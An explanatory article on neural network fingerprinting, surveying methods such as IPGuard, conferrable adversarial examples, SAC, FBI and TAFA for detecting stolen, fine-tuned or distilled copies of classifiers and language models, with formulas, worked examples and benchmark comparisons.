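# Model fingerprinting: identifying a deployed neural network and detecting stolen copies

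## What a model fingerprint is and what it is meant to show

A model fingerprint is a set of measurable traits that someone can use to recognise a trained neural network after another party has copied it, modified it or put it behind an online service. Early methods dealt with image classifiers, but most new ones target large language models, the networks behind chatbots. A developer who suspects theft can test whether a competitor's model carries their own model's fingerprint, and a customer can check whether a service really runs the model it advertises. Attackers can use the same techniques. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoK*, a survey of the field, that someone who knows which model runs inside an application can prepare an attack on it offline.

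### Weights, outputs and access

A neural network computes its output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Its weights are the adjustable numbers in those steps, and a large language model has billions of them. A random number generator produces the initial weights from a starting value called the seed. Training then adjusts the weights little by little until the outputs fit the training data. The trained weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has the file can run the model, copy it or train it further.

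Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far, the network's layers compute a list of numbers h, and a last step turns h into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*, write that step as

p(next token | text so far) = softmax(Wh + b),

where W and b are weights and softmax rescales a list of scores into probabilities that add up to one. The program picks a token, appends it and repeats. The pick is usually random, so the same model can answer the same question in two different ways. A setting called temperature controls how random it is.

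Customers normally use a commercial model only through an API, an interface that takes an input and returns an output. An image classifier returns a label such as "cat", sometimes with a confidence for each possible label. A language model returns text, and a few services add token probabilities. A tester who can only send inputs and read outputs has black-box access. A tester with white-box access can also inspect the model's weights and the values it computes while producing an output. Both terms describe access to the suspect model, which is the model being tested. The test is meant to find copies of the source model, whose owner can always inspect its weights.

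### How a model gets copied

The simplest way to steal a model is to take its file. *IPGuard* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2019), an early paper on classifier fingerprints, lists malware and insiders among the ways this can happen. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face, a public repository for models. Xu and colleagues report that the head of the French company Mistral then confirmed that it was an internal Mistral model, which an employee of a business partner had made public.

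Other developers publish their weights under a licence that may forbid commercial use or require credit. Copiers don't need to steal these weights, but they can still break the licence by how they use them. In 2024, the team behind Llama3-V released work derived from MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 without proper attribution, then withdrew it after public criticism.

Someone without a model's file can still copy the model by extraction, which means querying it through the API and using the answers to recover its weights or reproduce its abilities. The usual method for reproducing abilities is distillation, which trains one network on the outputs of another. Distillation is not improper in itself, since developers also use it to make cheaper versions of their own large models. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), the White House accused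 mostly China-based actors in April 2026 of using proxy accounts to distil American models. MeriTalk reported that on September 8 three US security agencies named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, which they said had drawn billions of tokens from American models over millions of interactions.

Anyone who has a model's weights can change them, for honest reasons or to hide where they came from. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. Quantisation stores each weight less precisely, for instance in 8 bits instead of 32, which makes the model smaller and faster. Merging combines two or more models into one, in the simplest case by averaging their weights. A derived model is one made by copying or modifying the source model's weights. An independent model is one made without using the source model's weights or outputs.

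### Identity, descent and imitation

"Is this our model?" can mean three things. An identity test checks whether the suspect is the source model itself. A descent test checks whether the suspect's weights come from the source's weights, possibly after many changes. An imitation test checks whether the suspect learned from the source's outputs. Published methods differ in which of these they test for, and their names do not always make this clear.

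Identity has more than one definition. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses a strict one. It tests whether an API's answers to a set of prompts have the same distribution as the reference model's at the same sampling settings, and any detectable difference counts against a match. *DistDNA* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead tries to identify which of 115 known checkpoints, or saved sets of weights, a service is running at an unknown temperature. In its experiments, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.8 moved a model's answers on average about as far as the typical distance between different models of one family (0.975 against 0.943, on a measure that runs from 0 to 1). By the first definition such a service has changed, but by the second it is still running the same checkpoint.

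*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) gives a cleaner definition of descent. It treats training as a fixed procedure A that turns starting weights θ⁰ into final weights θ = A(θ⁰). A includes everything except the starting weights, such as the data, their order and every design decision, so only θ⁰ is random. Two models are independent if their starting weights were independent, whatever happened afterwards.

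Four hard cases show how far apart the three relations are:

| Suspect model | Identity | Descent | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quantised copy of the source | Depends on the definition | Yes | No |
| A merge of the source with another model | No | Yes, from both | No |
| A network trained on the source's data from a different seed | No | No | No |
| A network trained from scratch on the source's answers | No | No | Yes |

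Users of fingerprints differ on whether a test should detect quantisation, the rounding of a model's weights. A customer who pays for the full-precision model wants to know if the provider has rounded the weights, and Gao and colleagues built their test to detect this. An owner looking for stolen copies wants a test that rounding doesn't affect, so that it still recognises a quantised copy.

Because of merging, one model may descend from another only in part. Zhu and colleagues can test pieces of two networks separately, and they identified which layers of Meta's Llama 3.1-8B were the starting point for each layer of the smaller Llama 3.2-3B. Under their definition, two models that different companies fine-tuned from the same public model are also not independent, although neither company copied the other. A positive result therefore does not by itself show who took from whom. For example,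 Zhu and colleagues confirmed that Miqu, a model leaked from Mistral, itself derived from Meta's Llama 2-70B.

For networks that differ only in their seed, the table has "no" in every column, but whether a test can detect this depends on what it measures. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) compared small language models trained from four seeds on the same text in the same order. It tested for correlations between internal activations on random inputs and classed two models as related when the p-value, the chance of so strong a correlation between unrelated models, fell below 0.01. Every trained model matched its own starting weights, with p-values of at most 0.003. None of the four mismatched pairs did, though one had a p-value of 0.035. Text alone gives a much weaker signal. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) trained three models on identical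 data with different seeds, then trained classifiers to tell which model had written a passage. The classifiers were right 44.5% to 46.1% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing. On six public models from different developers, where guessing gives 16.7%, the better classifier reached 85.0%. Much of what distinguishes one model's prose evidently comes from its training data, so a black-box test that relies on prose could mistake a model trained separately on the same data for a copy.

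A network trained from scratch on another's answers causes the most confusion, because researchers classify it differently. Zhu and colleagues count it as independent, while Shao and colleagues, who built a benchmark of 149 model instances called LeaFBench, list distillation among the ways of making a derivative. In the LeaFBench results, HuRef, which compares only weights, perfectly separated the "distilled" models from unrelated ones. Comparing weights can't link a student to its source if the student started from random weights, so this result is hard to explain unless the "distilled" models started from the source's weights and then learned from another model's answers. In that case, they are ordinary descendants.

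### Extract and Verify

Cao and colleagues described a fingerprinting method as a pair of functions, and Shao and colleagues carried the same form over to language models:

F = Extract(source)

Verify(suspect, F) = 1 if the fingerprint matches, 0 if it does not.

Extract runs once, on a model the owner controls. What it produces can be a summary of the weights, a record of internal activations, or a list of n inputs x₁, …, xₙ with the source model's answers y₁, …, yₙ. With such a list, Verify sends the inputs to the suspect and computes the matching rate, the share of inputs on which the suspect gives the source's answer:

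m = (number of i for which suspect(xᵢ) = yᵢ) / n.

The procedure returns 1 when m reaches a threshold τ that the tester set in advance. It need not be symmetric, so a list built from model A and tried on model B can give a different result from one built from B and tried on A.

Cao and colleagues also set goals that later authors mostly kept. Robustness means that the fingerprint still matches after somebody has fine-tuned, compressed or otherwise modified the source model. Uniqueness means that it does not match independent models. These two goals conflict, because an input that every competent classifier labels alike will keep its label after any modification but cannot distinguish the source model from others, while an input near the source model's decision boundary may change its label after the slightest adjustment. Efficiency concerns running time, which varies widely. Shao and colleagues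 timed eight methods for language models and found that the fastest finished in under 50 seconds, while one that optimises its own prompts took nearly 11,000. The remaining goal, fidelity, is that the method must not make the source model less accurate, which is guaranteed if the method does not change the model.

### Fingerprints and watermarks

Fidelity is where Cao and colleagues drew the line between fingerprints and watermarks. An owner embeds a watermark by interfering with the training, and extracts a fingerprint from a model that already exists. Interference has a price. They cite a watermarking scheme that cost an image classifier half a percentage point of accuracy for only 20 marked images. (Watermarks in a model's text are another matter, since they serve to trace the writing and not the network.)

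The distinction between fingerprints and watermarks blurred when researchers began to train secret responses into language models and called the result a fingerprint. Shao and colleagues follow the older usage and call such schemes watermarks. Xu and colleagues use "fingerprinting" for everything that identifies a model and divide it into intrinsic and invasive methods. *FNF* (2026) makes the same division, and *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) also treats a scheme that implants its signal through light extra training as fingerprinting. Usage is still unsettled. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) reserve the word for methods that leave the model untouched, while Hu and colleagues, writing four months later, refer to "implanted fingerprints".

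A model fingerprint can be intrinsic or planted. An intrinsic fingerprint comes from a model that nobody altered for the purpose. A planted fingerprint is a secret behaviour that the developer trains into the model before release, so it can't be used for models already in circulation. *Deep Intellectual Property Protection* (2023) points out that anyone with the unmodified model can extract an intrinsic fingerprint, so having a matching one does not prove ownership. *FBI* (2022), a paper on classifiers, adds that no fingerprinting scheme formally guarantees what is inside the black box, and compares this to human biometric traits.

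### Measuring how well a test works

To evaluate a method, researchers score derived and independent models whose history they know and measure how well the scores separate the two groups. The most common summary is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen derived model scores higher than a randomly chosen independent one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. An accuser also needs to know the error rates at a specific threshold. The false positive rate is the share of independent models wrongly flagged, and the true positive rate is the share of derived models correctly flagged. Papers often report the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%.

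Suppose two methods score the same nine models by matching rate:

| Method | Four derived models | Five independent models |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 | 0.95, 0.30, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 |
| B | 0.90, 0.80, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.50, 0.40, 0.35, 0.25, 0.10 |

Pairing each of the four derived models with each of the five independent ones gives 20 pairs. The derived model scores higher in 16 of them under method A, an AUC of 0.80, and in 13 under method B, an AUC of 0.65. But if the tester tolerates no false accusations, method A needs a threshold above 0.95 and detects no copies, because an independent model has the top score. Method B needs a threshold just above 0.50 and detects two of the four copies.

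One fingerprinting method can have a higher AUC than another but detect fewer derived models at a low false positive rate. On LeaFBench, TRAP, which searches for prompts to which the source model gives a preset answer, had an AUC of 0.712, compared with 0.654 for the test by Gao and colleagues. But at a 1% false positive rate, TRAP detected only 22.7% of derived models, while the other test detected 35.6%. HuRef, which had access to the weights, detected 94.3% at the same false positive rate.

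Black-box results have since improved a great deal. Zhang and colleagues report that Stemma achieved an AUC of 0.967 over 770 pairs of models and detected 87.8% of related pairs at a 1% false positive rate. They used different models from LeaFBench, so the figures are not directly comparable, and they assumed that the provider does not detect the test questions or tamper with the answers. The number of independent models tested also matters. With 50, one false match is a 2% false positive rate, so a claim about a 1% rate has to be based on seeing no false matches.

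## Classifier fingerprints from decision boundaries and shared mistakes

Most fingerprinting methods for image classifiers date from before 2025. They compare two models by checking whether both choose the same label for the same input. Such a fingerprint works for only one task. For example, photos chosen to test an animal classifier can't be used on a translation program. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* warns that methods based on small changes to the input suit image classifiers, which have well-defined boundaries between labels, but may work less well on language models.

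### Decision boundaries and adversarial examples

A classifier computes a score for every label, known as a logit, and returns the label with the highest one. If each possible image is a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value, the classifier divides that space into regions that each have one label. The decision boundary is where these regions meet. Cao and colleagues define it as the set of inputs x for which two labels i and j tie for first place:

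Zᵢ(x) = Zⱼ(x) ≥ Zₜ(x) for every other label t,

where Zᵢ(x) is the logit of label i.

Two networks with the same design and training data usually agree on ordinary photos, which lie far from their decision boundaries. But training is partly random, so their boundaries differ. A modified copy starts with the source model's boundary, and fine-tuning or compression normally moves it only a little. Boundary fingerprints assume that a copy's boundary stays closer to the source's than an independently trained model's does. Researchers can test this assumption but have not proved it.

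An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a classifier give a wrong answer. *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes the search for one as finding the smallest change δ to an image x with correct label y such that f(x + δ) ≠ y, where f is the classifier. The smallest such change moves the image just across the classifier's decision boundary, so adversarial examples show where the boundary lies. Some of them also fool other models trained for the same task, which makes them weaker fingerprints and could help a dishonest accuser make a false claim of theft.

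### IPGuard

IPGuard, which Cao and colleagues released in 2019 and published at a conference in 2021, searches for inputs near the boundary with its own objective function. For two labels i and j, it looks for the input x that minimises

max(0, Zᵢ(x) − Zⱼ(x) + k) + max(0, M(x) − Zᵢ(x)),

where M(x) is the highest logit among all the other labels. The first term is zero once label j leads label i by at least k. The second is zero when no other label beats i. When both are zero, j is in first place and i in second, with a lead of at least k.

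Suppose k is 1 and the search starts from an image with Zᵢ = 5, Zⱼ = 2 and M = 3. The first term is 5 − 2 + 1 = 4 and the second is 0, so the objective is 4. The program changes the pixels in whichever direction lowers the objective fastest. It stops as soon as both terms are zero, for example at an image with Zᵢ = 3, Zⱼ = 4.2 and M = 2.5, so the final gap between Zⱼ and Zᵢ is usually not much larger than k.

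The margin k controls how far the input lies from the boundary, and a larger k makes the fingerprint more robust but less unique. Cao and colleagues found that performance rose and then fell as k increased, except on ImageNet, where it had not begun to fall at the highest value they tried. They got the best results by starting with a training image and setting j to the label to which the source model assigned the lowest probability.

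The owner repeats the search to find 100 inputs, then uses them to compute a suspect's matching rate. Using 10,000 inputs made almost no difference.

Cao and colleagues wanted a more informative measure than AUC for choosing k, because AUC reaches 1 as soon as every copy scores above every independent model, however narrow the gap. Their measure compares the share of copies flagged with the share of independent models cleared at each threshold from 0 to 1, takes the smaller of the two, and averages the results over all thresholds. On this measure, IPGuard scored 0.94 on CIFAR-10, 1.00 on CIFAR-100 and 0.98 on ImageNet. Carlini and Wagner's existing method for making adversarial examples did about as well, but it took about 34 hours to produce 100 inputs for the ImageNet classifier, compared with about two hours for IPGuard. IPGuard is faster because it doesn't try to keep the change to the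 image small.

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of 60,000 tiny images in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet has over a million larger photos in 1,000 classes. Cao and colleagues made copies of a source model for each collection by fine-tuning it, by resetting and retraining its last layer, and by pruning, which means removing the smallest weights or whole groups of them. They pruned until the accuracy had dropped by about three percentage points. As independent models for the two CIFAR collections they trained 50 networks of the source's own design from other random starting weights, 20 networks of other designs and 10 random forests, a simpler kind of classifier. The matching rates were as follows:

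| Collection | Copies | 50 networks of the same design | Other independent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.71 to 1.00 (15 copies) | 0.00 to 0.09 | 0.00 to 0.03 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.99 to 1.00 (14 copies) | 0.00 to 0.02 | 0.00 to 0.01 |
| ImageNet | 0.90 to 1.00 (10 copies) | Not tested | 0.00 to 0.01 |

The most convincing evidence comes from the 50 networks of the same design. They had the same training data as the source and nearly the same accuracy, yet on CIFAR-10 any threshold between 0.10 and 0.71 would have separated all of them from all the copies. The lowest rate for a copy, 0.71, came from the most heavily pruned one. The ImageNet evidence is weaker because Cao and colleagues lacked the computing power to train networks of the same design and used ten public models with other designs instead. Even with no false matches among 80 models, the underlying false positive rate could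 be almost 4%.

All of these copies started from the source model's weights, so the experiment tests whether the method detects models derived from those weights. Cao and colleagues did not try extraction, and they named distillation as a likely way to evade their method.

### Copies trained on the source model's answers

Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019) showed in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples* that extraction defeats IPGuard. They trained some CIFAR-10 networks on images labelled by the source model and others on images with their true labels. IPGuard's inputs had the intended effect on 17.6% of tries with the extracted networks and 16.3% with the others, so they barely distinguished the two groups.

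Their own method looks for adversarial examples that carry over to such copies but not to independent models, which they call conferrable. The idea is that a network trained on the source model's answers also learns some of its errors, while a network trained on true labels has no reason to learn the same ones. To find these inputs, the owner first trains 18 copies on the source model's answers, called surrogates, and 18 independent networks on the true labels, called reference models. For an input x and a wrong label t, Transfer is the share of a group of models that answer t, and the score is

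Confer(x, t) = Transfer(surrogates) × (1 − Transfer(references)).

If 17 of 18 surrogates and 2 of 18 reference models answer t, the score is 0.94 × 0.89 = 0.84. Lukas and colleagues kept only inputs that scored at least 0.95. With 18 models in each group, an input reaches that score only if all the surrogates and none of the reference models answer t.

A share of models changes in jumps, so a program can't improve it in small steps. Lukas and colleagues therefore averaged the output probabilities of each group, combined the two averages as in the formula, and searched for a small change to the image that raised the result. Two more terms in their objective make the source model change its answer and keep the surrogates in agreement with the source model. No pixel value may change by more than ε.

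The inputs worked less well on networks that had not been used in the search. With ε at 0.01, new surrogates gave the intended label 85% of the time and new reference models 42%. With ε at 0.15, the figures were 98% and 75%, so larger changes made the fingerprint more robust but less unique. Reference models gave the intended label far more often than the 10% expected from guessing among ten labels. Lukas and colleagues found that many inputs involved similar classes, such as cats and dogs, which any classifier is likely to confuse, and that networks trained on the same data tend to share weaknesses. The fingerprint still separated ten unseen surrogate and reference models with an AUC of 1.0, compared with 0.63 for IPGuard.

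Some ways of training the copy remove the fingerprint. One is adversarial training, in which a developer adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data so that small changes to an image no longer alter the answer. When the copier trained a network from scratch this way, the matching rate fell to 15%, below the threshold of 75%, while the copy was about as accurate as the source model (89.8% against 89.3%). Transfer learning also removed the fingerprint when the copier took a network already trained on other photos and adapted it with the source model's own kind of data, but not when the copier only had similar images from another collection. The matching rate also fell as the copier obtained more true labels, though the fingerprint survived when up to half of the labels were true.

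Conferrable examples did less well in a later comparison. Guan, Liang and He (2022), in *Are You Stealing My Model?*, divided CIFAR-10 between owner and copier and let the copier use four different network designs. For copies trained on the source model's labels, conferrable examples had an AUC of 0.83 and IPGuard 0.81. When the copier added a short round of adversarial training, using only the source model's labels, these fell to 0.52 and 0.54, about chance. On a second dataset, Tiny-ImageNet, conferrable examples scored 1.00 before the adversarial training and 0.78 after it. The perfect score on ten models was therefore not matched consistently across this wider range of copies. Conferrable examples also took about seven hours to prepare, mostly to train the extra networks, whereas IPGuard took under eight minutes.

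### Calculating the distance from the boundary

IPGuard finds its margin k by trial and error, whereas Yang and colleagues try to calculate the right distance for each image. Their method, AnaFP, starts from an image x that the source model classifies with high confidence and finds the smallest change δ that reaches the decision boundary. It then moves the image further in the same direction, to x + τδ, where the stretch factor τ is greater than 1.

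Two conditions limit τ. Beyond the boundary, the lead of the new label grows at a rate c for each unit of distance, so at x + τδ it is about c(τ − 1)‖δ‖, where ‖δ‖ is the size of the change. If modifying the model can shift each logit by at most e, it can reduce this lead by at most 2e. The label is safe if the lead is larger than that, which gives the lower limit. For the upper limit, suppose every independent model gives the original label a lead of at least m, and its logits change by at most L per unit of distance. Its lead at the new point is then at least m − 2Lτ‖δ‖, and it keeps the original label as long as this is positive. Together,

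1 + 2e / (c‖δ‖) < τ < m / (2L‖δ‖).

For example, if ‖δ‖ = 0.5, c = 4, e = 0.5, m = 6 and L = 3, then τ has to be between 1.5 and 2.

Nobody can measure e, m and L over all possible copies and all independent models, so Yang and colleagues estimated them from six of each. With cautious estimates, no image met both conditions. They got 56 usable inputs only by replacing the near-worst values of m and L with middling ones. The formula is therefore a well-motivated guide to choosing inputs, but it gives no guarantee in practice.

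AnaFP seems to detect copies better than IPGuard. On 120 copies and 120 independent models for CIFAR-10, AnaFP had an AUC of 0.957 and IPGuard 0.715. AnaFP was almost perfect on pruned copies and scored 0.979 on fine-tuned ones, but only 0.756 on distilled ones, where IPGuard scored 0.559. IPGuard's score of 0.741 on fine-tuned copies is hard to reconcile with the perfect scores that Guan and colleagues measured. Fine-tuning can be light or heavy, and re-implementations of a method differ, so a score for fine-tuned copies is hard to interpret without the settings. *IrisFP* (2026) is another recent attempt to make adversarial examples both more robust and more unique.

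### Ordinary images instead of crafted ones

Adversarial examples can also fail as fingerprints because the operator of a suspect service may notice the strange inputs and refuse to answer them, or may clean up each image before it reaches the model. Several groups have therefore used unaltered photos instead. Most photos can't distinguish one model from another because all good classifiers label them correctly, so the photos must be chosen carefully.

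SAC (short for sample correlation), the method of Guan and colleagues, compares how a model's answers relate to each other. The tester sends n images to the source model and records for each the full list of output probabilities, oᵢ. For every pair of images the tester then computes the similarity of the two lists,

Cᵢⱼ = (oᵢ · oⱼ) / (‖oᵢ‖ ‖oⱼ‖),

which is 1 when the lists are proportional to each other. This produces an n × n table for the source model and another for the suspect. The test flags the suspect if the average absolute difference between the two tables is below a threshold. If the source model reacts in nearly the same way to two odd photos, a copy probably does too, even when it has learned new names for its labels. That is why SAC can test a copy that somebody has adapted to a different set of classes, where a matching rate has nothing to compare.

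Guan and colleagues tried two kinds of images. SAC-w uses training images that both the source model and a few surrogates misclassify. SAC-m needs no surrogates. It makes images that are hard to classify by cutting a patch out of one image, pasting it onto another and flipping the result, and it took 4.45 seconds to prepare. Both had an AUC of 1.00 on the CIFAR-10 copies trained on the source model's labels. After the adversarial training that had defeated IPGuard and conferrable examples, SAC-w still scored 1.00 and SAC-m 0.92. With ordinary unmodified images, the same calculation scored only 0.88 and 0.78.

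These results assume that the suspect service returns probabilities. If it returns only a label, the tester can substitute a made-up list of probabilities that gives most of the weight to that label and spreads the rest evenly. This worked for most types of copy, but for copies fully retrained on ten classes of CIFAR-100 the AUC was 0.0, which means that every independent model scored as more similar to the source than any copy did.

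*FBI* uses completely unmodified images and needs only labels. In its simplest form, the tester records whether each model gets each image right (Y for the source and Z for the suspect) and computes

D = 1 − I(Z; Y) / min(H(Z), H(Y)).

H is the entropy, which measures how unpredictable a model's record of right and wrong answers is. I is the mutual information, which measures how much one record reveals about the other. D is 0 for identical records and 1 for unrelated ones. Suppose the source is right on 30 of 100 images, and the suspect is right on 25 of those 30 and on 5 of the other 70. They agree on 90 images, yet D is about 0.52. An unrelated model that is right on 9 of the 30 and 21 of the 70 has a D of 1, although it agrees with the source on 58 images, because D discounts agreement that would occur by chance. D also ignores which wrong answer a model gives, so two models that make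 different mistakes on the same image count as agreeing.

The experiments covered 35 public ImageNet classifiers and 1,046 variants of them. With 100 random images and a false positive rate of 5%, the test detected 79.4% of variants. Detection rose to 91.1% when the source model had misclassified 70% of the images, and to 95.2% with images on which a large set of known models disagreed most. IPGuard detected 66.9%, though it was run with a faster search method than its original one. It did badly on variants that add random noise to the input several times and combine the answers, which blurs the decision boundary.

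If the tester knows that the service runs one model from a known set, far fewer images are enough. The tester can choose each image based on the answers so far and rule out candidates. In *FBI*, confirming or rejecting one suspicion took at most three images whenever the test reached a decision. The variants tested were all modifications of existing models, so these figures don't cover copies made by extraction.

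### The Anna Karenina baseline

*Queries, Representation & Detection* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) uses the simplest form of test for shared mistakes as a baseline. The tester picks an image that the source model misclassifies and sends it to the suspect. If the suspect gives the same wrong label, the test flags it as a copy. The baseline is named after the opening of Tolstoy's *Anna Karenina*, where happy families are all alike and each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. Similarly, good classifiers agree on the right answers but make different mistakes.

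An unmodified copy always fails this test, because it gives the same answer to everything. For a different model, Godinot and colleagues proved a lower bound on the chance of being cleared. Let α be the accuracy of the source, α′ the accuracy of the suspect and δ the share of all inputs on which the two disagree. (This δ has nothing to do with the δ in AnaFP.) Then

P(cleared) ≥ (δ − (1 − α′)) / (1 − α).

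The proof is a counting argument. Suppose the source and an independent suspect each get 100 of 1,000 images wrong (an accuracy of 0.9) and disagree on 150. When they disagree on an image that the source gets right, the suspect must be wrong, so this can happen on at most 100 images. The other 50 or more disagreements must be among the 100 images that the source gets wrong. A random image from those 100 therefore has at least a 0.5 chance of clearing the suspect, compared with 0.15 for a random image from all 1,000.

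More queries widen the difference. If the tester draws ten images independently and flags the suspect only when all ten answers match, the probability of wrongly flagging the independent model is at most 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. With ten random images it would be 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%. But this strict rule would also miss a copy that had been modified enough to change a single answer. With a looser rule, the owner needs to set a threshold by testing other models, as with IPGuard.

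The bound is also uninformative when the formula gives a negative number, as it would if the two models disagreed on only 8% of inputs. This happens when independent models share many mistakes, perhaps because some images are ambiguous or because both developers used the same wrongly labelled data. The theorem does not cover how often a modified copy keeps the source model's mistakes, which an accuser needs to know just as much.

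### What the comparison revealed about the tests

Godinot and colleagues compared the baseline with published methods by dividing every method into three parts. The query part chooses the inputs, the representation part turns the answers into something comparable, and the detection part makes the decision. The methods described so far look like this:

| Method | Query | Representation | Detection |
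|---|---|---|---|
| IPGuard | Inputs near the boundary | Labels | Matching rate |
| Conferrable examples | Adversarial examples that carry over to copies | Labels | Matching rate |
| SAC | Misclassified or patched images | Similarity of outputs for each pair of images | Average difference between two tables |
| *FBI* | Ordinary images, best if hard to classify | Right or wrong | Distance based on mutual information |
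| Anna Karenina baseline | Misclassified images | Labels | Matching rate |

A trained classifier can also decide whether a model is a copy, as in MetaV. Godinot and colleagues recombined the parts of four existing methods into about 100 new ones. Many were worse than the originals, but IPGuard detected about 10 percentage points more copies when its search started from images that the source model had misclassified. Most methods stopped improving after 50 to 100 queries.

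Overall, the baseline performed about as well as the best published methods on two of three sets of test models, and better than them on the third. The results for each kind of copy help explain how such a simple test could do this. With 100 queries and a false positive rate of 5%, the methods detected these shares of copies:

| Kind of copy | IPGuard | Random images | SAC | Anna Karenina baseline |
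|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Quantised | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fine-tuned | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Transferred to other data | 1.00 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pruned | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Trained on the source's probabilities | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Trained on the source's labels | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| Trained on the source's labels, with adversarial training | 0.02 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

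Even random images detected nearly every copy of the first three kinds, so a high score there doesn't show that a method is good. The methods differ on extraction, but averaging over all kinds of copy hides this because the easy kinds raise every method's score. IPGuard's 0.12 on extraction is little better than flagging 5% of models at random, while SAC scores 0.59 to the baseline's 0.46, as a more complex method should.

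The last row looks odd, since adversarial training should make a copy harder to recognise. This is probably because those copies came only from SACBench, the test models Guan and colleagues built for SAC, while the plain label copies came from all three sets. In SACBench, the copies and the independent models clearly differed in how often they repeated the source model's mistakes. In the other two sets, from the ModelReuse benchmark, these rates overlapped a good deal. Godinot and colleagues concluded that SACBench's models are especially well suited to SAC and probably too uniform to test a fingerprint properly.

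The 2026 experiments by Yang and colleagues suggest that a harder test does separate the methods. On CIFAR-10, the baseline had an AUC of 0.723, about the same as IPGuard and well below AnaFP's 0.957. On distilled copies, the baseline scored 0.616 and AnaFP 0.756. Yang and colleagues built both AnaFP and the test, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence. Even AnaFP's 0.756, their best result on distilled copies, means that about a quarter of the time, a random independent model looks more like the source than a random copy does.

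A match on shared mistakes also doesn't show how the suspect model acquired them. SAC and the baseline respond both to copied weights and to training on the source model's answers, so on their own they can't tell which happened. They also need a source model that makes enough mistakes. *FBI* acknowledges that it can't handle classifiers with almost perfect accuracy, and the baseline runs out of images for the same reason.

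## Fingerprints that work for any task

Boundary fingerprints and tests for shared mistakes both compare class labels, but many networks don't assign any. A regression network predicts a number, such as a drug dose. Suppose the source model recommends 31.2 mg for a patient and a lightly fine-tuned copy recommends 31.3 mg. These answers aren't equal, so they don't count towards the matching rate. There is also no boundary to search for, because the dose changes gradually with the input. Accepting close answers wouldn't separate the copy from an accurate independent model, which would also recommend a dose near 31.2 mg.

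A generative network turns random numbers into an image or other data, and no single output is the correct one. A segmentation network labels each pixel of an image separately. Two networks that both outline a cat well will still disagree about some pixels along its edge, so a test that requires identical answers fails here too. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that AnaFP, their boundary method, does not suit regression or other models without class labels.

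A fingerprinting method is task-specific if it depends on a kind of input or output that only some networks have. Researchers have built task-specific methods for classifiers, image generators and networks that process graphs, such as the structure of a molecule. A task-agnostic method follows the same procedure whatever the source model does. A method can work across domains and still be task-specific. In *Intellectual Property Protection for Deep Models*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) fingerprint models that process images, text or brain signals, but the method works only on classifiers because some of its test inputs lie near the decision boundary.

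### TAFA

TAFA, published in 2021, replaces the boundaries between labels with boundaries inside the network. Many networks are built from units that compute a weighted sum of their inputs and pass it through a function called ReLU, which returns the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. For any given input, each unit is therefore either on or off. As *Deep Intellectual Property Protection* explains, TAFA starts from a random input x₀ and looks for the most distant input x that leaves every unit in the first layer as it was:

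maximise ‖x − x₀‖₁ subject to A(x) = A(x₀),

where A(x) records which first-layer units are on, and ‖x − x₀‖₁ is the sum of the changes to all the input values. If the first layer is of a standard type (fully connected or convolutional), the condition amounts to a set of linear inequalities, and a program can find x quickly by linear programming.

For example, a network might have two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that each range from 0 to 5. One first-layer unit is on when x₁ > 1, and another is on when x₁ + x₂ > 4. At the starting point (2, 0.5), the first unit is on and the second is off. The search ends in the corner near (1, 3), where both units are about to switch. The units of an independently trained network switch at other places, so some of them will probably change between the starting point and the corner.

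With white-box access, the tester feeds each pair of inputs to the suspect and measures the fraction of first-layer units that switch on or off between the two. The score is 1 minus the largest fraction for any pair. If the worst pair switches 5 of 100 units, the score is 0.95. With black-box access, the tester has to infer the switches from the outputs. As the input moves along a straight line, the output of a ReLU network changes at a constant rate until a unit switches, and then the rate changes. TAFA estimates the score with an algorithm called PointsOnLine.

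*LiteGuard* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) argues that TAFA is not fully task-agnostic because it assumes ReLU units and continuous outputs. Many newer networks, including most language models, use smooth activation functions, with no sharp switch between on and off. A service that returns only a label gives the same answer along most of a line of inputs, which hides the bends in the network's output.

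### MetaV

*MetaV* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2022) avoided both assumptions by training a second network to recognise copies. It uses only a model's outputs and works on any set of models with the same input and output dimensions.

The owner first assembles a set of copies and a set of independent models. To make the copies, the owner modifies the source model in as many ways as a thief might, by pruning it, fine-tuning it, retraining some layers or distilling it into a new network. The independent models can include small networks trained on the same data, public models adapted to similar data, and unrelated models.

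The owner then creates 100 inputs, initially random, and a small network called the verifier. Each model in the two sets processes all 100 inputs. The verifier receives the 100 outputs joined into one long list and returns p, the probability that the model is a copy. A training program adjusts the verifier's weights and the inputs themselves to maximise

log p(S) + average of log p(C) + average of log(1 − p(M)),

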